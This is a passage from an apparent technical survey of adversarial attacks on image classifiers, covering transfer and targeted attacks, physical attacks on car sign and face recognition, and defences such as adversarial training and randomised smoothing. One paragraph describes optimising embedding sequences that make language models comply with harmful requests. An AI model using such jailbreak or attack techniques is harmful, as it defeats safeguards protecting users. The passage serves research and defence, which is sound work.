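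To test whether fragile features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture and chose a new label for it.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network give the picture that label.
3. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with their new labels.
4. They tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

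A picture of a cat might now have the label "deer", along with a perturbation that a person could barely notice. When the new labels were random, a new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. This suggests that the perturbations were more than meaningless quirks of the first network, because a network trained on such quirks should learn nothing about real deer.

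Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of a model's 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Ilyas and colleagues had a second version that avoids this problem by giving every class the label of the next one, so all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call a real deer a dog. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, an ability it could only have learned from the perturbations. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%.

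This could explain transfer, since if two networks learn the same fragile features from similar data, a perturbation that changes those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the second version of the dataset, which they had computed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from it were also the ones that perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled most often after normal training. The result directly links learning from perturbations to being vulnerable to them, though five architectures is a small sample.

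Nakkiran (2019) observed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attacker could also use the experiment's perturbations to poison a training set while leaving all the labels correct. The network would train on pictures of cats that had the fragile features of deer and were labelled "cat", and would learn to label real deer as cats. By swapping the labels in the original result, he calculated that this network would give real images the shifted label 43.7% of the time. The attacker would have to alter every training picture, compared with 0.1% to 1% of them in most of the clean-label attacks on a chosen input.

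### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main point was that not all adversarial examples work this way. He looked for perturbations that would fool one network, f, while ten others kept giving the right answer:

minimise L(f(x + δ), target) + average of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y) over the ten other networks

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the mislabelling experiment. The last two rows of the table show what a network learned from pictures with shifted labels.

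| | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the original network with the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfer the target label to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on correct labels after training on them | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after training on them | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but hardly ever transferred. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the correct labels and instead learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels. Nakkiran called such perturbations "bugs" because they exploit faults in one classifier that have no basis in the data.

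He also showed that bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. He trained a network to distinguish black pictures from white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could separate them robustly against changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But once the network had learned to reproduce the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. Stopping training early avoided the problem.

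Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing bugs would not make models robust. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their comparison of learning and transfer, and the new point fitted the existing trend, in which models don't learn from perturbations that don't transfer.

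This settles much of the disagreement about transfer. An attacker who wants to fool other models needs perturbations based on features the models share, and standard attacks often find such perturbations. The two sides differ more on how much ordinary networks rely on fragile features. Engstrom and colleagues noted that their networks learned more from the perturbations than from the visible shapes. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment, the networks learned more from the shapes, even with standard perturbations, so the answer seems to depend on the details of the attack.

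*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are. It argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose embeddings from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish perturbations that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which depend on a particular set of weights.

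### Robust models as surrogates

If transfer depends on shared features, the choice of surrogate should matter as much as the attack method. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small visible details, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns. A surrogate that ignores the most fragile patterns but still responds to these details might therefore share more features with other models.

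Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested surrogates like this in targeted attacks. They used versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of different overall sizes, starting from zero. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, gave each a random target label, and computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks assigned the target label to the perturbed pictures.

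| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained to resist size 0.1 | Surrogate trained to resist size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.1 amounts to less than a tenth of one brightness step for each value in a colour picture. Training a single surrogate to resist changes this small still roughly doubled the attack's success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT, even though ViT has a very different design. The attack method was the same in all three columns, so the improvement came from the surrogate.

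Success against the convolutional victims peaked with a surrogate trained at a size of about 0.1 and declined as surrogates became more robust, while ViT and CLIP were more vulnerable to attacks from the surrogate trained at size 1. Springer and colleagues think that a very robust surrogate doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use, so its perturbations leave those features unchanged. The advice from Demontis and colleagues to choose a smooth surrogate would also imply an initial improvement, but shared features explain the later decline more naturally.

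Springer and colleagues point out that when a targeted perturbation transfers between two networks, this suggests that both rely on similar information and use it in the same way. Two ordinary networks are unlikely to be this similar, which helps explain why targeted transfer between them is so difficult.

Perturbations from ordinary surrogates almost never produced the target label on adversarially trained victims, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied this on a larger scale with untargeted attacks. They assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. To test transfer, they computed perturbations for 2,000 ImageNet pictures on both versions of four small architectures, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. The table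 shows the victims' average accuracy on the perturbed pictures, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

| Surrogate | Victims with adversarial training | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| With adversarial training | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Switching to surrogates with adversarial training lowered the defended victims' accuracy by about 35 percentage points, but the ordinary victims' by only about 6. A defended model can therefore look much safer than it is if its developer tests it only with ordinary surrogates, as Fenaux and colleagues also found. The numbers should be compared only within each column, because they aren't adjusted for the victims' accuracy on clean pictures, which probably differed between the two groups. For that reason, the 13.16% does not show that defended models are easier to fool than ordinary ones.

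Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training could create a risk for everyone, because each published robust model gives attackers a better surrogate. Their results support this most strongly when the victim is also a robust model, which probably relies on similar robust features. Adversarially trained surrogates also did better across different architectures, with a convolutional surrogate and a transformer victim or the reverse.

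### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Models can learn the same features and still represent them differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is why attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on a model's internal representations usually don't.

They start with two networks that give identical answers. The first computes an embedding φ(x) and multiplies it by the weights w. The second rotates the embedding, so that the same information is spread differently over its numbers, and rotates the weights to match. A perturbation of the picture has exactly the same effect on both networks, because they compute the same function. Now suppose the attacker adds a change directly to the embedding, chosen to have the greatest effect on the first network. If Q is the rotation that relates the two networks,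 the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is:

w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation, this cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Its typical size is about √(2/πH) for an embedding of H numbers, or 3.5% for an embedding of 512.

The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so input attacks are certain to transfer between them. Real networks only compute similar functions, so Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They then computed universal targeted perturbations on one to seven of these networks, adding them either to the picture or to the output of an internal layer. Perturbations of the picture worked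 about as well on unseen networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the original networks but rarely on the others. Those applied to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

The budgets in this experiment ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255, so the high transfer rates for pictures are weak evidence about perturbations that people can't see. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is more informative, because attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer even though the networks had the same architecture and training data.

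This result favours the shared-features account, because the networks share their responses to patterns in the input. It also fits the formula from Demontis and colleagues. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient with respect to the picture, so the cosine between those gradients is 1, even though their gradients with respect to the embedding can point in unrelated directions.

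Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. They optimised a sequence of 80 embeddings to make one model comply with harmful requests, and inserted it directly before the embeddings of the user's text. Earlier researchers had transferred attacks made of ordinary text, but this sequence rarely affected other models, even those with embeddings of the same length. The exceptions were models whose internal representations were closely aligned. Products that share an unmodified encoder are the extreme case, because their embeddings are identical.

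## From 2018: steering other image classifiers to a chosen label

If two models share features, an attacker can use them to transfer an error from one model to the other. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker has to find the features that the models share for one particular class. In 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues, perturbations computed on one surrogate made other ImageNet networks output the chosen label at most 5% of the time. By 2026, the best attacks computed on a single surrogate succeeded on most pictures against several undefended networks, with smaller changes to each picture. Much of the progress came from keeping attacks from relying on details specific to the surrogate.

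### Overfitting to the surrogate

Most of these attacks repeat the fast gradient sign method in small steps. If xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size, an attacker who wants the label "cat" computes:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), cat))

After each step, the attacker cuts back any pixel value that has moved beyond the budget.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe a trade-off between fooling the surrogate and fooling other networks. A single large step uses only the gradient at the original picture, so it often fails even on the surrogate. Many small steps nearly always fool the surrogate, but they tend to produce a picture that only that network misclassifies. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. In one untargeted test, switching from one step to many raised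 the success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, from 72.3% to 100%, but lowered it on a related network, Inception-v4, from 28.2% to 22.8%.

Targeted attacks are more likely to overfit the surrogate. Reaching the "cat" region takes more steps than leaving the "dog" region, and each step can make the overfitting worse.

### Momentum and random transformations

Dong and colleagues proposed that the attacker should follow a running total of the gradients instead of only the latest one:

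gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), cat) / ‖∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), cat)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, so dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same weight. The number μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and the rescaled gradients for one pixel are 3, 2, −1 and 2, in some small unit. The running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, all positive, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction at the third step, where it would have reversed without momentum.

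With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. The method also won both the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at a major machine learning conference in 2017.

However, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that momentum on its own did little for targeted transfer. They argue that it steadies the attack's direction without making that direction a better route to the target class. Random resizing helped much more. At each step, the attacker may shrink or enlarge the picture by a random amount and pad it, then compute the gradient on the result:

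xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(T(xₜ)), cat))

T is the random transformation. A pattern that works only at one size and position stops lowering the loss once T resizes the picture, so the attack has to find patterns that work more generally.

An attacker can also average the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the picture, usually approximated by computing one gradient and blurring it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, shifting alone made as little difference as momentum, possibly because the blur is the same at every step while the resizing changes. Combining momentum, resizing and shifting worked best.

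### Raising the target's score for longer

Zhao and colleagues also thought that earlier researchers had stopped their targeted attacks too soon. These attacks had typically run for 20 steps or fewer, as untargeted attacks did, but their success was still rising at that point, and a real attacker has no reason to stop there.

Cross-entropy loss makes poor use of extra steps. If s is the surrogate's score for "cat" and p is the probability it gives to "cat", the loss changes with the score at the rate:

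∂L/∂s = −1 + p

When p is 0.5 the rate is −0.5, but when p reaches 0.999 it is only −0.001. The surrogate is then almost certain that the picture shows a cat, and the attack has little left to gain, even though another model may still answer "dog". Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped the softmax and used the score itself:

L = −s, so ∂L/∂s = −1

This loss rewards a higher cat score equally at every step, however certain the surrogate already is.

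A shrinking gradient can't be the full explanation, because these attacks use only the gradient's signs, which stay the same until the computer rounds the values to zero. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. An attack can lower cross-entropy by raising the "cat" score or by suppressing other scores such as "dog", but it can lower the score loss only by adding evidence for "cat", which may be more useful on other models.

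*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the effect of extra steps, using the score loss with momentum, shifting and resizing. In one pairing of surrogate and victim, targeted success was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. In a much harder pairing, it rose only from 0.6% to 2.8%.

An attacker can also improve a finished perturbation by fine-tuning it and averaging the intermediate versions, as in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024). With a ResNet-50 surrogate and cross-entropy loss, this raised the targeted success rate from 30.5% to 60.2% on VGG-16 and from 3.9% to 13.6% on Inception-v3.

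### Clean features and local regions

Other methods make the surrogate harder to fool while the attacker computes the perturbation. In Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), the attacker passes the altered dog picture through the surrogate and, after certain layers, randomly blends its features with those of unrelated, unaltered pictures. The perturbation has to make the surrogate output "cat" despite this interference, so it can't depend on an easily disrupted combination of features inside one network.

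A surrogate may classify a dog photo mainly by the dog's head, while the victim relies more on the body or the background. A perturbation that puts all its cat features around the head may then fail on the victim. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposes optimising copies of the target in many regions of the picture, so that a victim will probably respond to at least one of them. It also argues that perturbations spanning the whole picture depend on complicated interactions between distant regions. Earlier research had linked such interactions to poor transfer.

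An earlier attack, SU, rewarded perturbations that produced similar features in the whole picture and one random crop of it. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that adding SU to other methods improved targeted transfer in every combination it tested, by an average of 6% in one case. SU did badly in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, but that benchmark tested each method separately, so its results may understate the value of methods that work best in combination.

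In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) put much of the change in a visible second object in the scene. They report that the attack transfers better between models, especially when the object resembles the target, but the change is no longer a small perturbation.

### Several surrogates

Liu and colleagues had combined surrogates by averaging their probabilities, which lets the attack neglect one of them. Dong and colleagues averaged the scores instead:

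s(x) = w₁s₁(x) + … + w_K s_K(x), where the weights w add up to one

For example, take two classes and four surrogates. Three surrogates score "cat" 4 above "dog", and the fourth scores it 20 below. If the attacker averages the probabilities, "cat" gets about 74%, so the loss is only 0.31 and the attack seems nearly finished. If the attacker averages the scores, "cat" is 2 behind, its probability is 12%, and the loss is 2.13. The fourth surrogate then has much more influence on the next step. Dong and colleagues found that averaging scores worked better than averaging probabilities or losses.

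Using more surrogates doesn't help much if their architectures are all too different from the target's. In targeted tests by Wang and colleagues, the basic ensemble attack produced the target label at least 98.9% of the time on three convolutional networks, which were probably among its surrogates. It succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of four transformers. SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate to make its loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights, reached 18.3% on ViT, one of the transformers.

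This agrees with *BlackboxBench* (2023), another comparison of attacks, which found that adjusting the surrogate greatly narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust surrogates are another example.

### Targets that the surrogate has no label for

All these methods need a surrogate with an output for the target class, but a company's model may have labels that no public network has. If the attacker wants a picture classified as a particular product and the surrogate has only animal labels, the methods can't be used because the surrogate has no score for that product.

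When the surrogate model lacks the label the attacker wants, the simplest solution is to aim for its closest label and hope that the victim model returns a related one, as Clarifai sometimes did in the test by Liu and colleagues. The CLIP-based attack by Xu and colleagues replaces the missing label with a text description.

In principle, an attacker who has labelled pictures of the target class doesn't need a surrogate that already has that label. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) trains small yes-or-no classifiers to detect the target from the outputs of the surrogate's internal layers. The attacker then changes the dog picture until one of these classifiers identifies it as the target and the layer's output is far from what it was for the original picture. Zhao and colleagues object that this quickly becomes a lot of work, because each target needs a separate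 classifier for every layer the attacker uses.

A third approach trains a generator, a network that produces the perturbation for any picture it receives. One such method, TTP, trains the generator so that the surrogate's whole output for altered pictures resembles its output for real pictures of the target. The surrogate therefore doesn't need a label for the target. Untargeted generators can learn from a different kind of picture, such as paintings, and still work on photographs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one such generator misled VGG-16 99.2% of the time and ViT 38.3%. However, all the victims in those tests used ImageNet's labels, so the results don't show how well a chosen label transfers to a model with entirely different labels.

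### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, each with a correct label and an assigned target. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1.6/255 per step and 16/255 in total. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as their only surrogate. The victims included three other convolutional networks, four transformers (among them ViT and Swin) and five defended models.

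Untargeted attacks can overfit severely to the surrogate model. The plain iterative attack fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of pictures but ViT on only 7.5%. A single-step attack fooled ViT on 11.9%, although it fooled the surrogate less than half the time. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its rate on ViT to 14.5%. The best untargeted attack, OPS, reached 90.6% by combining many random transformations of the picture with random noise.

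The table below gives targeted success rates. The averages in the last column leave out the surrogate, which the published averages include. L2T, which chooses a new combination of transformations at each step, and OPS were both developed for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | Average of the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
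| Score loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 11.2% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.4% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% | 36.4% |
| L2T | 100% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 45.2% | 33.8% |

In the paper's own table, L2T averaged 56.6% and Everywhere 41.3%, and L2T did at least as well as Everywhere on every model. The text nevertheless calls Everywhere the state of the art on nearly all the models, though this may refer only to attacks designed for targeted use. The text also says that such attacks generally beat those borrowed from untargeted work, which the table doesn't support either. Among the attacks that transform the picture, the four designed for targeted use averaged 20.7% and the five borrowed ones averaged 31.9%.

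The score loss can probably do better than it did here. It produced the target label on only 57.2% of pictures when tested on its own surrogate, while most of the other attacks with the same surrogate reached at least 97%. Even the cross-entropy baseline in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reached 30.5% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, which is higher than the score loss's rate here. Differences in set-up can therefore matter as much as the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues warn that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones.

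Some papers report a different measure, which makes transfer look more successful. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* defines the targeted transfer rate as the share of pictures successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim. For the score loss on VGG-16, this rate could be as high as 22.8 out of 57.2, or 40%.

Adversarial training stopped almost every targeted attack in the benchmark. Apart from OPS, no attack produced the target label on more than 0.3% of pictures. Springer and colleagues had much more success against adversarially trained models by using robust surrogates, so the benchmark result doesn't establish that these models are safe.

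The OPS result of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model needs checking. OPS appears to have done better on each of the five defended models (36.3% to 70.0%) than on any undefended victim (13.0% to 34.3%), the reverse of its untargeted results. The paper doesn't explain this, and it describes all the targeted attacks as having limited success against defences. A single misprint is unlikely, since the row's published average matches its entries.

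The five defended results may count any wrong label as a success. The paper's only formula for success is the untargeted one. In its untargeted tests, even weak attacks scored about 40% on the adversarially trained model, so 45.2% would be an ordinary untargeted result. Until somebody repeats the test, that figure is not good evidence that a targeted attack can defeat these defences.

### Traffic signs in real cars

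Laboratory tests give the altered file directly to a classifier, whereas a car has to find a sign in a moving scene, recognise it and decide what to show the driver. *DARTS* (2018) reported that in drive-by tests its best altered signs succeeded about 97% of the time against a classifier the attacker could not inspect, but the researchers had supplied the recognition system themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system.

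A larger test found that such successes were rare. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use plainly visible printed stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign, rather than to make it read a different one. They computed each sticker on two public object detectors, then drove past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs at 5 mph in a rooftop car park.

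Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five car-sign pairs. With three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, but used different attacks and different surrogates.

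The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on research models. Their individual rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two attacks that succeeded had the lowest published rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its designers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle.

Wang, Xie and colleagues think the cars' memory may explain part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a car see a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability q at each of n independent moments, the chances are:

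hiding a sign: qⁿ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten moments were independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment would hide it at all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Real moments aren't independent, because successive camera pictures are similar, but the calculation shows why an average over separate pictures can be misleading. The researchers found that some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less once they accounted for memory, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

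Memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed, because the car without it resisted all six combinations and the two successful attacks fooled a car that had it. The researchers didn't try to make the cars detect false signs. That would be closer to forcing a chosen label, and memory should make it easier.

They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is probably too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

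### Face recognition and cropping

Face recognition systems also process a picture before the main model receives it. A detector finds the face, which the system then crops and resizes. An encoder computes an embedding of the face, and the system compares it with the embeddings of known people. These systems have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker changes the embedding instead of a class score.

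Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested how much the first stage, face detection, matters. They gave the attacker the victim's exact encoder but varied the detector, comparing seven open-source ones on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The attacks tried to prevent a match with the right person, which is easier than causing a match with a chosen stranger.

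When the attacker and the victim used the same detector, at least 99% of the altered photographs avoided a match. With different detectors, the success rate fell to as little as 22%, though it stayed at 98% or more between three detectors that cropped faces similarly. The resizing method made little difference. Even with the same detector, the perturbation could shift the detected face slightly and weaken the attack.

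Two products with the same encoder are therefore not always equally vulnerable to the same altered picture. But an attacker can prepare for different crops much as for different classifiers. Croft and colleagues did this by computing perturbations over several detectors and resizing methods at once. For one attack, this raised the success rate against the detector that was hardest to fool from 66% to 90%. They had used that detector to compute the perturbations, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an unfamiliar one.

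## From 2018: defences by training, noise and voting

### Training on the worst perturbation

The most common defence against perturbations is adversarial training. Early versions trained networks on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, and these networks often still failed against attacks that took several steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal more exactly, as one problem inside another:

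choose θ to minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where the maximum is over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i

The attacker solves the maximum by finding the perturbation that raises the loss on picture x the most, and the developer solves the minimum by finding weights θ that keep the loss low even then. For each batch of training pictures, the developer starts from a random perturbation within the budget, changes it in several small steps that raise the loss, and updates the weights on the perturbed pictures. Each batch needs new perturbations because the old ones may stop working once the weights change.

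A loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above 50%. If the highest loss for a picture is below 0.69, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. But gradient steps may miss the highest loss, so a low loss found this way is not a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and ended at very similar losses every time. They conjectured that other attacks using gradients would not do much better.

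Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried with full access to the network, and 64% when the perturbations came from another model. The conjecture has held up fairly well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists a network from the same paper at 44.04%. Under the same attacks, four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2%, and one of them scores 0.00%, no better than an undefended network.

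### The cost of robustness

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. The attacker has full access to the model, and any wrong label counts as a success. This is a harder test than a transferred attack with the same budget. The table shows the leading models on three datasets. CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared defended models with undefended ones of the same architecture.

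| Dataset and budget | Leading model's clean accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost by defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. It comes from a model that uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. When RobustBench added stronger attacks for three other MeanSparse models, their robust accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. One of them fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and dropped from first place to second. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

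The best undefended CIFAR-10 models reach a clean accuracy of 99.5%. The leading robust model seems to lose very little accuracy when compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, which reaches only 94.78%, but it is much larger than that network, and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic pictures.

Those developers, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also estimated what more computing could achieve. Attacking every training picture with ten gradient steps makes each step of training about nine times as expensive as usual, and their largest run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, it is:

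L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they trained, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone will not solve the problem with current methods.

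In a small test, people gave the original label to only about 90% of the attacked pictures, which helps explain the ceiling. When the network is robust and the pictures are tiny, a perturbation of 8/255 can make a horse stop looking like a horse, but the benchmark still counts the network's new answer as a mistake.

### Training against other models' attacks

A developer who expects transferred attacks can train a model on perturbations from other models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) did this to fix a fault in one-step adversarial training. A network trained on its own one-step perturbations can learn misleading gradients, which weaken the perturbations, so the training loss falls without a real gain in robustness. Perturbations from other, fixed networks don't depend on its gradients, so it can't weaken them in this way. The best network trained with this method won the first round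 of a 2017 competition for defences, but its designers later acknowledged that more elaborate transfer attacks greatly reduced its accuracy.

*PubDef* (2023) updated the idea by training against attacks from a selection of public models. It reported that its ImageNet model kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its clean accuracy was 78%, only two percentage points below that of an undefended model. This loss is small because the defence isn't designed to stop an attacker who has the weights. If the weights leak, or an attacker finds a surrogate unlike the public models, much of the protection could disappear.

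Attacks from other models are also useful for testing a defence. One RobustBench entry adds a component to someone else's robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the evaluators added perturbations computed on the original network. The original network scores 66.56%, so the component apparently made direct attacks harder without making the model more robust.

### Whether publishing a defence helps attackers

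Fenaux and colleagues tested nine untargeted attacks and found that they worked better against defended models when the attacker's surrogate was defended too. A company that announces its model is defended therefore tells attackers which kind of surrogate to use. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers modelled a game in which the company chooses whether to defend its model and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate. The table shows the error rates for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

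| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company always uses a defended model and says so, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.41% of pictures. If it keeps its choice secret, it can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let q be the probability that it does. The best q is the one that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

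58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy reduces the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, the reduction ranged from zero to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the reduction was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but the harm they measured is very small. It also comes from a restriction in their game, which doesn't let the company announce that it chooses at random. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the company could publish q and lose nothing, because q is already chosen for the attacker's best possible response. The game doesn't cover publishing a model's weights or the details of its defence, which could help attackers much more.

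The attacker probably doesn't need to know how strong the defence is, either. The researchers used ten surrogates of increasing robustness and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks built on it worked against other defended models.

### Certificates from random noise

Adversarial training can't rule out that a stronger attack will succeed, but randomised smoothing can, within a certain distance of the original picture. The developer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much the picture can be altered without changing that label.

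Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network labels a noisy copy of the picture "dog" with probability p, which is more than a half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount and so makes some noisy pictures less common and others more common. In the worst case for the defender, the network labels as "dog" exactly those pictures whose likelihood falls by the largest factor. These pictures lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

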